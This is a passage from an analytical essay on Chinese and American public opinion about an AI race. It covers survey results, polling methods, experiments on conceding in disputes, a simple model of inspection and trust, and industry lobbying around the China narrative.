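No known Chinese survey includes questions like Gallup's about matching a rival's AI weapons, but two questions about other disputes show how much the answers might depend on the subject.

China Pulse asked about American restrictions on visas for Chinese students and workers. Forty per cent wanted Beijing to restrict Americans in return, 32 per cent wanted no change, and 28 per cent wanted China to encourage more Americans to come. So most respondents did not want to match the American policy. But when Tsinghua University's security institute asked whether China should take countermeasures if the United States raised tariffs, 85 per cent said yes. The most common reason was to safeguard national dignity,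 ahead of protecting industries or gaining leverage in negotiations.

The tariff question described an American attack on the whole economy, while visa restrictions affect fewer people and China may benefit from not imposing its own. Chinese citizens could see a large American AI programme as similar to either the tariffs or the visa restrictions. If they saw it as an attempt to hold China back, the reaction to tariffs suggests that a great many would want China to respond.

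In the same survey, 79 per cent of respondents believed that the United States was trying to contain China's development and rise, while 13 per cent thought it wanted healthy competition. The parallel experiments also found strong Chinese distrust of American motives.

### Fear of a blockade and fear of the technology

The Tsinghua survey, reported in the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), did ask about AI. In July and September 2025, its 2,000 online respondents rated 17 possible threats to China from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The table shows the two AI items and three others.

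| Threat to China | Average | Rated high or very high |
|---|---|---|
| **Strategic competition with the United States** | 3.60 | 60% |
| **Technological blockade and decoupling** | 3.28 | 44% |
| **AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields** | 3.05 | 34% |
| **Uncontrolled general or super-intelligent AI** | 2.86 | 30% |
| **Terrorism** | 2.63 | 23% |

Respondents were more afraid of other countries denying China technology than of AI escaping control, which ranked thirteenth. This ranking gives people a reason to favour faster AI development, because a country that expects to be cut off from foreign technology needs to make its own chips and models. But a substantial minority, 30 per cent, did worry about AI escaping control. Respondents were also asked to rate threats to China, so they may not have thought of a danger to all of humanity.

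Respondents also gave technological rivalry less weight than talk of an AI race would suggest. Only 8 per cent called technological competition the most important factor in relations with the United States, while 52 per cent chose economic and trade interests. Some of those who chose trade may have been thinking of American export controls on chips.

### Optimism and the last bus

Chinese respondents are among the most positive in the world about AI. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review by Stanford University's HAI institute, uses Ipsos polls from 30 countries. It reports that the share of Chinese respondents who said AI products have more benefits than drawbacks rose by 9 percentage points between 2022 and 2025. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, the share is now above 85 per cent in China and below 45 per cent in the United States. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reports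 a global figure of 59 per cent for 2025.

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a study by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne, found that only 10 per cent of Chinese respondents thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. But 67 per cent were still concerned about negative outcomes, and 51 per cent had experienced or seen some themselves. Sixty-three per cent thought AI needed regulation, while 69 per cent thought current safeguards were sufficient, so at least 32 per cent believed both. These respondents may be endorsing the rules China already has, whereas Americans who want AI regulated are more likely to want new rules.

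Optimism about AI has not removed the fear of losing work to it either. S&P Global (2026) found that about half of adult internet users in both China and the United States agreed that AI might replace their jobs. If the two publics expect the same threat, they must differ in what they think it will lead to.

The Asterisk essay traces the difference to the 1990s, when China exposed its state-owned companies to the market. More than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999, many of them in the industrial north-east. Their work units had also provided their housing, medical care and schools. People in the south-east were growing rich from the same reforms. Many Chinese concluded that nobody could stop such a change and that those who failed to adapt had themselves to blame.

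The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, the fear that anyone who misses the current opportunity will never get another. People once saw learning English as the last bus, and later learning to code. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic courses on AI. In 2026 people queued outside technology companies to have engineers install an AI agent called OpenClaw, even though the government had warned of its security risks.

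If the essay is right, feeling that it is hopeless to refuse AI may lead some people to tell pollsters that it does more good than harm, and the usual questions can't distinguish them from enthusiasts. But the essay's evidence is history and anecdotes, and a simpler explanation is that respondents have seen AI and earlier technologies bring benefits. In the KPMG study, 82 per cent of Chinese respondents said they had experienced or observed benefits from AI, and many have seen high-speed rail and mobile payments improve their lives within a few years. The essay accepts that some of the enthusiasm is genuine.

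Whether people are eager to use AI or afraid of falling behind matters for a race. Someone who uses AI only to keep up with colleagues might be relieved if everyone slowed down together, while an enthusiast would lose something. A pollster could tell them apart by asking whether they would want AI to develop more slowly if it slowed for everyone.

But people can also fear that their country will be left behind. Chinese schools teach that China suffered invasion and humiliation because it missed the industrial revolution, and Mao adapted a line of Stalin's into the saying "those who fall behind get beaten". A person who applies that lesson to AI would support matching the United States, and might accept considerable risk to do so.

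### What students thought in 2024

One survey asked more directly about AI risk and the United States, but only among students. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the two most prestigious in China. The answers are now dated, because they were collected nine months before DeepSeek reached the top of the American app charts.

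| Statement or question | Agree or support | Disagree or oppose |
|---|---|---|
| **AI will do more good than harm for society** | 80% | 7% |
| **The Chinese government should regulate AI** | 85% | 6% |
| **AI will be developed safely without US-China cooperation** | 26% | 61% |
| **Pause large-scale AI development worldwide for at least six months** | 35% | 43% |
| **AI could eventually threaten the human race** | 17% | 64% |

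The third result is probably the most relevant to an AI race. Students had to disagree with the statement to say that cooperation was necessary, so a habit of agreeing with every statement can't explain the result. But a student who thought AI would be unsafe with or without cooperation would also have disagreed.

More than a third of the students would have paused large-scale AI development, although most were optimistic about AI and few expected it to endanger humanity. In an earlier survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research organisation, 27 per cent of Chinese respondents supported a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and 6 per cent wanted to pause all research on large models. But 91 per cent thought that every large model used in public services should have to follow an ethics and safety framework. Support for a pause was lower in both surveys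 than in American polls from 2023, where it ranged from 51 to 61 per cent.

Corvino and Li warn against treating the students they surveyed as representative of the Chinese public. These students know more about AI than most people, and they are more likely to build it or profit from it than to lose a call-centre job to it. About 60 per cent of respondents were men, who were somewhat more optimistic than women. The students also chose to take part, after seeing the survey on their university's students-only online forum.

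Other surveys suggest that such people differ from the rest of the public in their views on AI safety and the United States. In the conjoint experiment, across all seven countries, a proposal's safety raised its chance of being chosen by 8.5 percentage points less among people with high education, high incomes and professional jobs than among people with none of these. In the Chicago Council's survey, people with a college education were somewhat more likely to see the United States as a friend. The students may therefore have been less cautious about AI than other Chinese people and more willing to work with Americans. Their views also matter because some of them will go on to run China's laboratories and ministries.

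### Who answers a Chinese survey

Most of these surveys are online and use quotas. A company invites members of its panel until it has enough people in each group, such as women over 60 from the north-east. Quotas make a sample resemble the country on the chosen traits but not necessarily on others. China Pulse matched its sample on traits including age, gender and region. If the panel has too many high earners, the survey will understate how many people see the United States as a threat, because only 42 per cent of the wealthiest respondents did.

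The Chinese sample in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* has a clearer bias. Forty-six per cent of its respondents had a university degree or expected to get one. The survey firm weighted the answers to correct for this, but no respondent's weight was below 0.75, so graduates and students still made up at least a third of the weighted sample, far more than their share of Chinese adults. Since people with high education, income and job status gave safety less priority, a more typical sample might have shown a slightly stronger preference for it.

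The Chicago Council's telephone survey is the only one of these to use random sampling. The research organisation NORC drew 91,806 mobile numbers from China's four state-owned networks. Interviewers tried each number up to eight times and interviewed whoever answered. They spoke Mandarin or a local dialect, and all were born in mainland China, in case an unfamiliar accent put people off.

Random dialling reaches people who never go online, but it has other problems. China has more than 1.75 billion phone subscriptions, well above its population, so some people have more than one number and were more likely to be called. NORC completed about one interview for every 92 numbers. Many of those numbers would have been unused or unanswered, but people who agree to talk to a stranger about foreign policy may be unusually interested in it or unusually trusting. NORC reports a design effect of 1.77,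 so its 1,002 interviews are about as precise as 570 from a simple random sample, with a margin of error of just over 4 percentage points.

The phone and online surveys broadly show that Chinese opinion of the United States is poor, so one odd panel is unlikely to have produced the result. They could all still share an error, such as respondents holding back their views.

### Safe answers

Even respondents who aren't terrified can falsify their preferences if they suspect that somebody might see their answer, know which answer the authorities would like, and have little reason to give another. Corvino and Li promised their students anonymity but needed their WeChat account names to pay them between 3 and 20 yuan. In the telephone survey, a stranger called people on their own number.

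Chinese respondents could answer several of the questions about AI safely by agreeing with official policy. Beijing promotes the technology, regulates it and calls for international cooperation, and the students favoured all three. Corvino and Li acknowledge this, but point out that support for regulation was also high in the United States, where nobody has to fear the government's reaction to a survey answer. In the conjoint experiment, Chinese respondents preferred government to technology firms by the widest margin of any country. They may sincerely trust the government, or they may have been wary of choosing anyone else.

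Some answers look more candid. When Corvino and Li asked students which risk of AI worried them most, the most common first choice was surveillance or loss of privacy, a politically sensitive subject in China. About half of Chinese internet users said AI might take their jobs.

One way to ask a sensitive question without learning any one person's answer is a list experiment. People in one random group read four harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which. A second random group reads the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "China should slow down its AI work even if America gets ahead". If people in the first group agree with 2.10 statements on average and those in the second with 2.35, about 25 per cent agree with the sensitive statement. If only 10 per cent agree when asked directly, some people are probably hiding their opinion.

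This protection makes the result less precise. If the number of statements people agree with has a standard deviation of 1 and each group has 500 people, the 25 per cent estimate would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Halving that margin would take 4,000 respondents in total, more than any of the Chinese surveys described here had.

In another method, randomised response, each respondent tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads say yes whatever they think, and those who get tails answer truthfully. If 60 per cent say yes, about 50 points come from people who tossed heads. The other 10 points come from the half who tossed tails, so about 20 per cent of people actually agree. A conjoint experiment also partly hides respondents' opinions, because a person who chooses a proposal might have liked any of its three features.

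Chinese respondents might misstate their views less on a question about AI leadership and safety than on most questions. The Communist Party's economic programme of July 2024 called AI critical to China's modernisation and also called for a system to oversee its safety, so respondents who had to choose between the two would have no obvious official answer to copy. A direct question about whether China should let the United States get ahead would be much riskier to answer.

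None of these methods can correct for censorship that changes what people sincerely believe. Kafura and colleagues list China's closed media environment among the difficulties of polling there, and an experiment in the Tsinghua survey shows how much news can affect opinions. Respondents rated the United States 35 out of 100 on average after reading negative reports about trade with it, 48 after positive reports, 50 after neutral reports, and 41 after reading nothing.

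Real events can have a similar effect. After Washington and Beijing announced a trade deal on 12 May 2025, 20 per cent of people in the telephone survey called the United States a friend, up from 13 per cent. Support for a policy of friendly cooperation rose from 18 to 28 per cent. The people interviewed later may have differed from those interviewed earlier, and some may have felt freer to speak well of America once their government had done so. But if much of the change was sincere, Chinese opinion about an AI race could also shift quickly in response to what Beijing says about it.

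## Whether the two publics would accept mutual restraint

A government that agreed to limit its AI work would have to persuade its own public that it had not simply given in. Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the approval a leader loses by backing down. If 60 per cent of citizens approve of a leader who stays out of a dispute, but only 45 per cent approve of one who threatens to fight and then backs down, the audience cost is 15 percentage points. Although the idea is easiest to apply to elected leaders, surveys of more than 5,000 Chinese adults in 2014 and 2015 found strong evidence of audience costs in China too.

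No known experiment has measured the audience cost of limiting AI. Experiments on territorial disputes and tariffs provide the best available evidence by showing what kinds of concession the two publics tolerate.

### Explaining a concession

In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2017) used a 2015 survey experiment to test how a Chinese leader could make a concession less unpopular. Respondents in China read about a hypothetical conflict with Japan. Approval of a leader who made concessions rose above the baseline if he promised economic sanctions instead of force, appealed to China's identity as a peaceful country, pointed out that a conflict would harm China's development, or accepted mediation by the United Nations. Approval fell below the baseline, especially among nationalists and hawks, if he backed down in the face of American military threats.

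The baseline was support for making concessions, so a higher figure doesn't mean that people preferred a concession to standing firm. But the pattern suggests that they minded China appearing to obey the United States, as it does in the fifth version. In the four successful versions, China appears to choose restraint for its own reasons.

Beijing might therefore find it easier to defend a limit on AI as good for China's development than as a response to American pressure. Quek and Johnston tested military threats, not export controls, but economic pressure could have a similar effect. In the Tsinghua survey, the most common reason for wanting to respond to American tariffs was national dignity.

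A rival can also make it easier for a leader to concede. In *Untying Hands*, Quek (2021) found that one country could reduce public disapproval of the other country's leader for backing down by reassuring that country, presenting the concession as the right thing to do, or making a threat of its own. The finding about threats seems to contradict the Chinese result. A threat may give a leader a good excuse to back down, because fighting has become too dangerous, but it can also make him look bullied. When the threat came from the United States, the Chinese public seems to have reacted mainly to the bullying.

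Both leaders could also tell their publics that they had won. In the trade-war experiment in Koo and Quek's *Win-Win Deescalation* (2024), claiming victory helped Beijing with its own public, but an American claim of victory could undermine that effort. A president who told Congress that an AI agreement had locked in America's lead might gain votes there but reduce Chinese public support for the agreement. If both governments described the agreement as protection against accidents, neither would have to contradict the other, though no experiment has tested this.

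Winning over the public at home may not improve a leader's reputation with the rival, either. In a study listed on the University of Hong Kong page, Quek, Shoko Kohama and Atsushi Tago ran experiments in Japan about its real dispute with China. Strategies that reduced public disapproval of backing down also led the domestic public to see less damage to the leader's reputation, but they generally did not help his reputation abroad.

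### When one country goes first

In *Deescalating a Trade War*, Quek and Yeung (2026) studied what happens when one government makes a concession and the other has to respond. They ran parallel experiments in April and May 2023 with 1,913 Americans and 1,601 Chinese. Respondents imagined that the two countries were in a costly trade war in 2025 and that one had removed tariffs on $100 billion of the other's goods. The second country then removed tariffs on $150 billion, $100 billion or $50 billion of goods, or none. Quek and Yeung randomly varied which country went first and how the second responded.

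The table shows the share of respondents who approved of how their own country had handled the situation.

| Tariffs removed by the second country | Americans, US second | Chinese, China second | Americans, US first | Chinese, China first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$150 billion** | 67% | 79% | 77% | 76% |
| **$100 billion** | 72% | 77% | 79% | 76% |
| **$50 billion** | 69% | 84% | 63% | 67% |
| **None** | 45% | 70% | 60% | 63% |

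Americans clearly wanted their country to return a Chinese concession. Their approval was 27 points higher when the United States matched the concession than when it did nothing. The equivalent gap in China was only 7 points, which could be due to chance because only about 200 people read each version. However, Chinese approval was 14 points higher when China returned half of the American concession than when it returned nothing.

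But 70 per cent of them approved even when China gave nothing back, so Beijing would have faced little pressure to respond. Communist Party members strongly supported their country whatever it did. Some respondents may have been unwilling to criticise it, although Quek and Yeung avoided asking about the leader or the government by name.

It is less certain that a concession by one side raises support for restraint on the other. In every version, one country had already cut its tariffs, so there was no comparison group whose rival had done nothing. People might have approved of lower tariffs anyway, because they had all read that the trade war was costly.

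The closest comparison is between two scenarios in which the respondent's own country cuts tariffs on $100 billion of goods. Among Americans, approval of the cut was 72 per cent when it answered a Chinese cut, and 60 per cent when the United States went first and China refused to respond. The equivalent Chinese figures were 77 and 63 per cent. Chance is unlikely to explain either gap, and the results suggest that each public is more willing to accept restraint when the other country shows it too. However, part of the gap may come from annoyance at an open refusal, which people would not feel if the rival had not yet answered.

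These results are more hopeful than those of the 2016 experiment, in which Chinese respondents who considered the American view became more inclined to escalate after the United States stepped back. The new respondents didn't do that exercise, and the dispute was about trade, where both countries gain from giving way. Still, Chinese citizens evidently don't treat every American concession as a weakness to exploit.

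### Fair exchanges and who pays first

Each public judged its own country's partial concessions more generously than the other country's, an asymmetry also found in security dilemma thinking. When their own country matched half of the other's concession, 69 per cent of Americans and 84 per cent of Chinese respondents approved. But when their country conceded first and the other matched only half, approval was barely higher than if the other had offered nothing.

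This could be a serious problem for an AI agreement because restraint in AI has no common unit, such as dollars for tariffs. The two governments would have to decide, for example, how many idle chips in China equal a cancelled training run in the United States. Each government could sincerely believe it had matched the other's restraint while the other country's public felt cheated.

Americans also care about who gains more. In August 2018 Yeung and Quek asked 850 Americans about removing import limits in a way that would benefit both the United States and a trading partner. Support fell by 0.71 points on a 0-to-6 scale when respondents learned that China would gain more than the United States, but by only 0.29 points when the country gaining more was unnamed. An AI agreement could raise the same objection however the two governments designed it, because a freeze would keep the leading country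 ahead and a common ceiling would let the other catch up.

The order of the steps also affects public support. *The Problem of Sanctions Relief* reports survey experiments in both countries about a settlement to the trade war. Chinese respondents were more supportive of making concessions if the United States lifted its sanctions immediately, while Americans wanted to keep the sanctions until China had delivered what it promised. Exchanging small concessions on the same day would partly avoid this conflict, because neither side would have to wait long for the other's concession.

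Restraint is easier with tariffs than with AI. Removing a tariff lowers prices at home, everyone can see whether it has been removed, and a government can restore it within days. A country that pauses its AI work may give up something it wants, can't easily check that its rival has paused, and may not be able to make up the lost time.

The 2023 figures could also be out of date. American opinion on trade seems to have moved away from confrontation. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* reports that 34 per cent of Americans now favour broad reductions in trade with China, down from 57 per cent in 2021.

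Many Americans may see Chinese commercial AI as a military concern. American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank, surveyed 1,000 people about Chinese companies in May of that year. Seventy per cent said that the Communist Party controls both the companies and the military, so anything that helps one can help the other. Someone who believes this would have little reason to trust an agreement that restricted military AI but left commercial laboratories alone.

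### Polls on AI agreements

No known poll from 2026 asks Americans whether they would support an AI pause or treaty if China joined too. The nearest evidence from that year comes from Engagious' small focus groups, where most of the conservative men who feared that China would carry on alone supported a binding international agreement.

Several polls have asked about international cooperation on AI without that condition. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Broadly Favorable to Participating in International Agreements*, published soon after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, found that 70 per cent wanted the United States to join a treaty limiting the development and military use of AI. In February 2024 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 3,610 registered voters. According to TMCnet (2024), 77 per cent favoured an international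 agency that would set standards for large-scale AI and inspect developers for compliance.

The most recent national result is much less favourable. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters from 15 to 18 May 2026, 51 per cent wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49 per cent wanted it to act independently (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

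| Poll | Proposal | Inspection or enforcement, as reported | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chicago Council on Global Affairs, under President Biden** | Treaty limiting AI development and military uses | None | 70% |
| **Program for Public Consultation, February 2024** | International agency for large-scale AI | Monitoring and inspection | 77% |
| **Fox News, May 2026** | Coordinating regulation with other countries | None | 51% |

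Opinion may have changed since 2024, but the questions also differed in ways that could explain the drop. Fox News gave respondents the option of acting independently, which sounds attractive to anyone who dislikes foreign interference, while respondents in the older polls judged one proposal at a time. Voters also can't tell from the word "coordinating" that other countries would have to give anything up.

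In the same Fox News poll, 80 per cent said that AI regulation should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. At least 29 per cent of voters must have wanted both this and for America to write its own rules, so support for independent rules does not necessarily mean support for faster AI development. Some may have thought that waiting for other governments would take too long.

Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans favoured independence. But Republicans can support international controls. In the 2024 survey, 71 per cent of them wanted the inspecting agency, compared with 84 per cent of Democrats.

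Republicans and Democrats agreed even more closely about a treaty banning autonomous weapons, which 74 per cent of Americans supported in summer 2025. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts support at 75 per cent among Republicans and 77 per cent among Democrats. The proposal included an international agency to enforce the ban. Republicans may find such agreements acceptable because of enforcement, but the polls differ too much to be sure.

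The weapons survey is especially useful because respondents considered the case against the treaty before answering, including the argument that restraint by the United States and its allies could give enemies an advantage. Between 60 and 64 per cent found the opposing arguments convincing, while 74 to 81 per cent found the supporting ones convincing. Many people therefore took the danger of being exploited seriously and still wanted the treaty. Respondents did not have to say whether the United States should sign if China refused. Support had fallen from 81 per cent in 2024, although the earlier survey covered only registered voters.

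Polls about a pause also do not measure support for mutual restraint. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Common Dreams reports that 68 per cent of more than 1,300 likely voters supported the proposal in a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm.

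According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence. But the American pause would end when the domestic rules were ready, whatever China did. So the result is closer to support for a unilateral pause, like the one just under two-thirds of adults backed in the Future of Life Institute (2025) survey.

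A pollster could measure how much China's participation affects American support for a pause by asking one random group about an American pause, another about a pause that China joins, and a third about a joint pause with inspections. The same design would work in China, where the closest evidence is that, in 2024, 35 per cent of elite students supported a worldwide pause.

### Wanting a deal with a government one distrusts

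Most Americans polled on the question did not expect China to keep an agreement. In a poll by America's New Majority Project, published by mid-2024, 74 per cent did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international limits on AI. The share was 82 per cent among Republicans and 66 per cent among Democrats. Only 4 per cent of all respondents trusted the party a great deal. The poll predates DeepSeek's success and the recent recovery in American views of China, so opinion may have changed.

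People who distrust the other country can still want mutual restraint. In the Stag Hunt example, an American gets 4 if both countries hold back and 2 if both race, so an agreement that both sides keep is better than a race. The chance that China complies affects only whether it is safe to rely on the agreement. Without inspection, holding back is the better choice only if that chance is above two-thirds. An American who puts it at 30 per cent expects 1.2 from holding back and 2.3 from racing, and would refuse to rely on a promise alone.

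Inspection lowers the threshold. If inspectors catch cheating early enough for the other country to resume racing without having lost ground, that country gets 2 instead of 0. If *p* is the chance that China complies and *d* is the chance that inspectors catch it in time if it doesn't, holding back is worth 4*p* + 2*d*(1 − *p*). Racing is still worth *p* + 2, so holding back is better when *p* is above (2 − 2*d*) ÷ (3 − 2*d*).

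| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Trust needed to favour holding back |
|---|---|
| **0%** | 67% |
| **50%** | 50% |
| **75%** | 33% |
| **90%** | 17% |

If inspection has a 90 per cent chance of detecting a violation, the citizen who gives China only a 30 per cent chance of complying should support the agreement, because holding back is now worth 2.46 and racing 2.3. This citizen could truthfully tell pollsters both that China can't be trusted and that the United States should sign. Inspection would not have this effect if it came after the rival had already built a decisive system.

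Inspection can also make the rival more likely to comply. Suppose complying is worth 4 to China and cheating successfully is worth 5, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while getting caught would return both countries to a race worth 2. If the chance of detection is *d*, cheating is worth 5 − 3*d* on average, which is less than 4 when *d* is above one-third. Even inspection that misses cheating more than half the time could therefore deter a government that cares only about its own payoff.

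Public promises may add a little to this. Quek's *Type II Audience Costs* (2017) examines the approval leaders lose when they promise not to fight and then do. A leader who announced a pause in AI and secretly broke it might lose approval in a similar way. But citizens would have to find out first, and a government that controls the news could keep many of them from doing so.

Some Americans would accept limits on AI even without an agreement with China. In a poll by America's New Majority Project, 66 per cent initially preferred policies limiting rapid AI development in the United States, and at least 40 per cent both wanted limits and distrusted the Chinese Communist Party to accept any. Only 43 per cent agreed that the Party leading in AI threatened American safety more than rapid development at home.

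The payoffs in the example can't explain that combination, but different ones can. Someone who considers a two-country race more dangerous than a race by China alone might score the first at 0 and the second at 1. With the other payoffs unchanged at 4 and 3, holding back scores one point higher than racing whatever China does, so the choice doesn't depend on trust. Others may not have had China in mind when they first answered.

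Chinese citizens would also have to judge whether the United States would keep an AI agreement, and no known survey has asked them what they expect. They tend to see American policy as an attempt to hold China back, and they could point to the Iran nuclear deal, which the United States abandoned. Inspection would probably have to reassure the Chinese public at least as much as the American public.

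## Whether public opinion binds either government

The public's willingness to accept limits on AI affects policy only if its government notices and has a reason to care. American officials may fear losing votes. Chinese leaders face no national election, but they may still fear public anger or find it useful to claim they do.

### What American elites think the public wants

Officials can't follow public opinion if they misread it. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (2026), Kertzer and four colleagues used seven paired surveys from 2004 to 2024, with 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the American public. The elites came from government, Congress, universities, think tanks, the media and interest groups. These elites guessed what share of Americans held various views, and the researchers compared their guesses with the real figures for 24 questions.

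The guesses had almost no relation to the answers, with a correlation of 0.06. The elites mostly erred by thinking the public was more inward-looking than it was. On average, 80 per cent underestimated support for engaging with the world, and 93 per cent overestimated support for pulling back from it. Even elites who favoured an outward-looking policy tended to underestimate how many Americans agreed with them. The elites seem to have relied on a stereotype of the public, much as Americans in the study by Ames and colleagues relied on a stereotype of the Chinese.

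In a 2018 experiment, elites and ordinary Americans read about an African country that had invaded its neighbour. Public support for sending American troops was 19 percentage points higher when NATO backed the intervention than when NATO opposed it. The elites expected a difference of only 4 points. Ordinary Americans also underestimated public support, but by about 15 points less than the elites did.

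The researchers' examples concern trade, climate agreements, NATO and Ukraine, not AI. An official who believes the stereotype that Americans want little to do with other countries may underestimate support for an international inspection agency, and may also underestimate how many people would pay to compete with China. Researchers could ask congressional staff what share of voters would accept stricter AI rules at the risk of losing the lead, then compare their guesses with the polls. No published survey appears to have done this.

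### Whether leaders react as citizens do

A government that ignores public opinion might still act as the public would, if leaders and citizens think alike. Kertzer's 2022 analysis of 162 treatments, each tested on both elites and the public, supports using public samples to study leaders. After he corrected for the number of comparisons, the effects on the two groups differed detectably in only 19 cases, or 12 per cent.

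In *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, Guntermann and Lenz (2022) found that this result survived many checks, but they doubted how much it proved. Only 28 treatments detectably changed the public's answers, and only 30 changed the elites'. If a treatment affects neither group, the two will look alike however differently they think. Where both groups reacted, the effects differed 63 per cent of the time. That figure comes from few treatments, and differences are easier to detect when effects are large, so it doesn't show that elites and the public usually react differently.

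This matters for the 2016 experiment in China and the United States because perspective-taking did change what respondents wanted. Perspective-taking is therefore one of the treatments for which it is least certain that leaders respond as citizens do. The experiment's results are a reasonable first guess about how officials would react, but only an experiment on officials could confirm them.

Kertzer also compared the two groups' foreign policy opinions. In 2016 the correlation between them was 0.38, but after he adjusted for demographic differences, it was at least 0.76 in every year he studied. Much of the gap therefore came from the elites' demographics rather than their knowledge. Older people and men attach more importance to American leadership in AI, so a government made up largely of older men might care more about leading than the public does, even without special insight into China.

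### Pressure to sound tough on China

Officials also hear from advisers and think tanks, who may not say everything they believe. In *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) surveyed 495 American foreign policy professionals between August and October 2023 and interviewed 55. Most of those surveyed worked for think tanks or other nongovernmental organisations.

The survey found less agreement on policy than talk of a Washington consensus suggests. Most respondents viewed China unfavourably, but 93 per cent (weighted by party, age and gender) rejected declaring a new Cold War. Thirty-four per cent agreed that the United States had to contain China rapidly to keep itself and its allies secure, and 43 per cent disagreed.

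Cerny and Truex write that about a quarter of respondents reported pressure to sound more hawkish, but their detailed figures are a little lower. 108 people, or 22 per cent, said that they or their colleagues had felt social pressure to express certain views on China policy. Of the 75 who described an example, 60 described pressure to be more hawkish or critical. The least confrontational quarter of respondents reported pressure about twice as often as the most confrontational quarter.

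To see whether people hid their opinions, Cerny and Truex asked a random half of respondents to enter their names and promised the others anonymity. Giving a name made little difference overall. But among people who reported pressure, those who gave their names were more hawkish on several questions, by roughly a quarter to half a point on a five-point scale. This comparison was exploratory, and the question about pressure came at the end, so being asked for a name might have influenced who reported pressure. Some people with friendlier views of China also dropped out when asked for their names, which probably made the measured effect too small.

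Interviewees rarely described outright censorship. More often, they described what Cerny and Truex call discourse mirroring, presenting an idea in the language of threat to make it more persuasive. For instance, someone who wants more money for AI safety research might argue that it would help the United States beat China. A listener could then count that person as another supporter of a race. The findings may not generalize well, since only 6 per cent of the people contacted took part and few were Republicans, but they are enough to show that some experts express tougher views than they hold.

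Advisers can influence decisions. In another study, Kertzer and three colleagues analysed 2,685 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. The more hawks dominated the debate, the more likely presidents were to choose confrontation, even after the researchers accounted for the presidents' own dispositions.

### Who promotes the race message

Leaders and companies also influence public opinion. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces American fears of losing to China back to 2017, when the Chinese government announced that it aimed to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money. One official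 later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technology such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

Companies and investors have since used the message against particular laws. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission to the Trump administration on its AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that Anthropic and Google also invoked China or global competition in their submissions.

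American officials have cited the same threat from China in support of opposite policies. Those under President Biden used it to justify restricting exports of advanced chips, while President Trump's adviser David Sacks argued that America wins if the world, including China, runs on American technology. So even if the public fully accepted that the threat is real, it would not have chosen between these policies.

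Transformer has its own interest here, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supported two research organisations that helped shape the Biden strategy. But the article criticises that strategy, so it isn't simply defending its funder's side. It also says that some people who warn about China are sincere.

Silicon Valley's warnings about Chinese competition can be self-serving and still be accurate. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls China the principal American competitor in AI, with state-backed industrial policy, leading technology firms, a large scientific workforce and a vast home market. Chinese developers have responded to U.S. chip restrictions with more efficient models and software. Someone who distrusts Silicon Valley's motives could still reasonably want the United States to compete.

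The critics mostly dispute the narrower claim that Beijing is racing to build superintelligence and dominate the world with it. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that this narrative is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes the related argument that the real race is mainly between American companies.

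China's published plans partly support the critics. According to Transformer, its AI+ Initiative focuses on spreading AI through the economy and does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 refers only to exploring paths to general AI. But published plans may omit secret government work, and the heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, say they want to build AGI.

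*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also raises the danger that China might start racing because Americans believe it already is. The claim that China is racing would then have helped to cause China to race. The evidence that this claim has persuaded the American public is weaker, since people in the September 2026 AP-NORC poll ranked competing with China below every other goal they rated.

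### The midterms as a test

The November 2026 congressional elections gave voters a chance to punish a president who disagreed with them about AI. *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism* (Zapler, 2026) describes how Trump dismissed AI executives' pleas for regulation in September, calling their warnings a "HOAX". By then 57 per cent of Americans gave his handling of AI poor marks, up 7 points from March, and 23 per cent approved. A White House spokesperson replied that Trump's instincts had always put American workers and communities first.

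The AI industry also tried to influence the elections. According to Transformer, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a campaign group, Leading the Future, which raised more than $100 million. It planned to support candidates who shared its "pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Spending on that scale could affect who wins a seat, regardless of what voters there think about AI.

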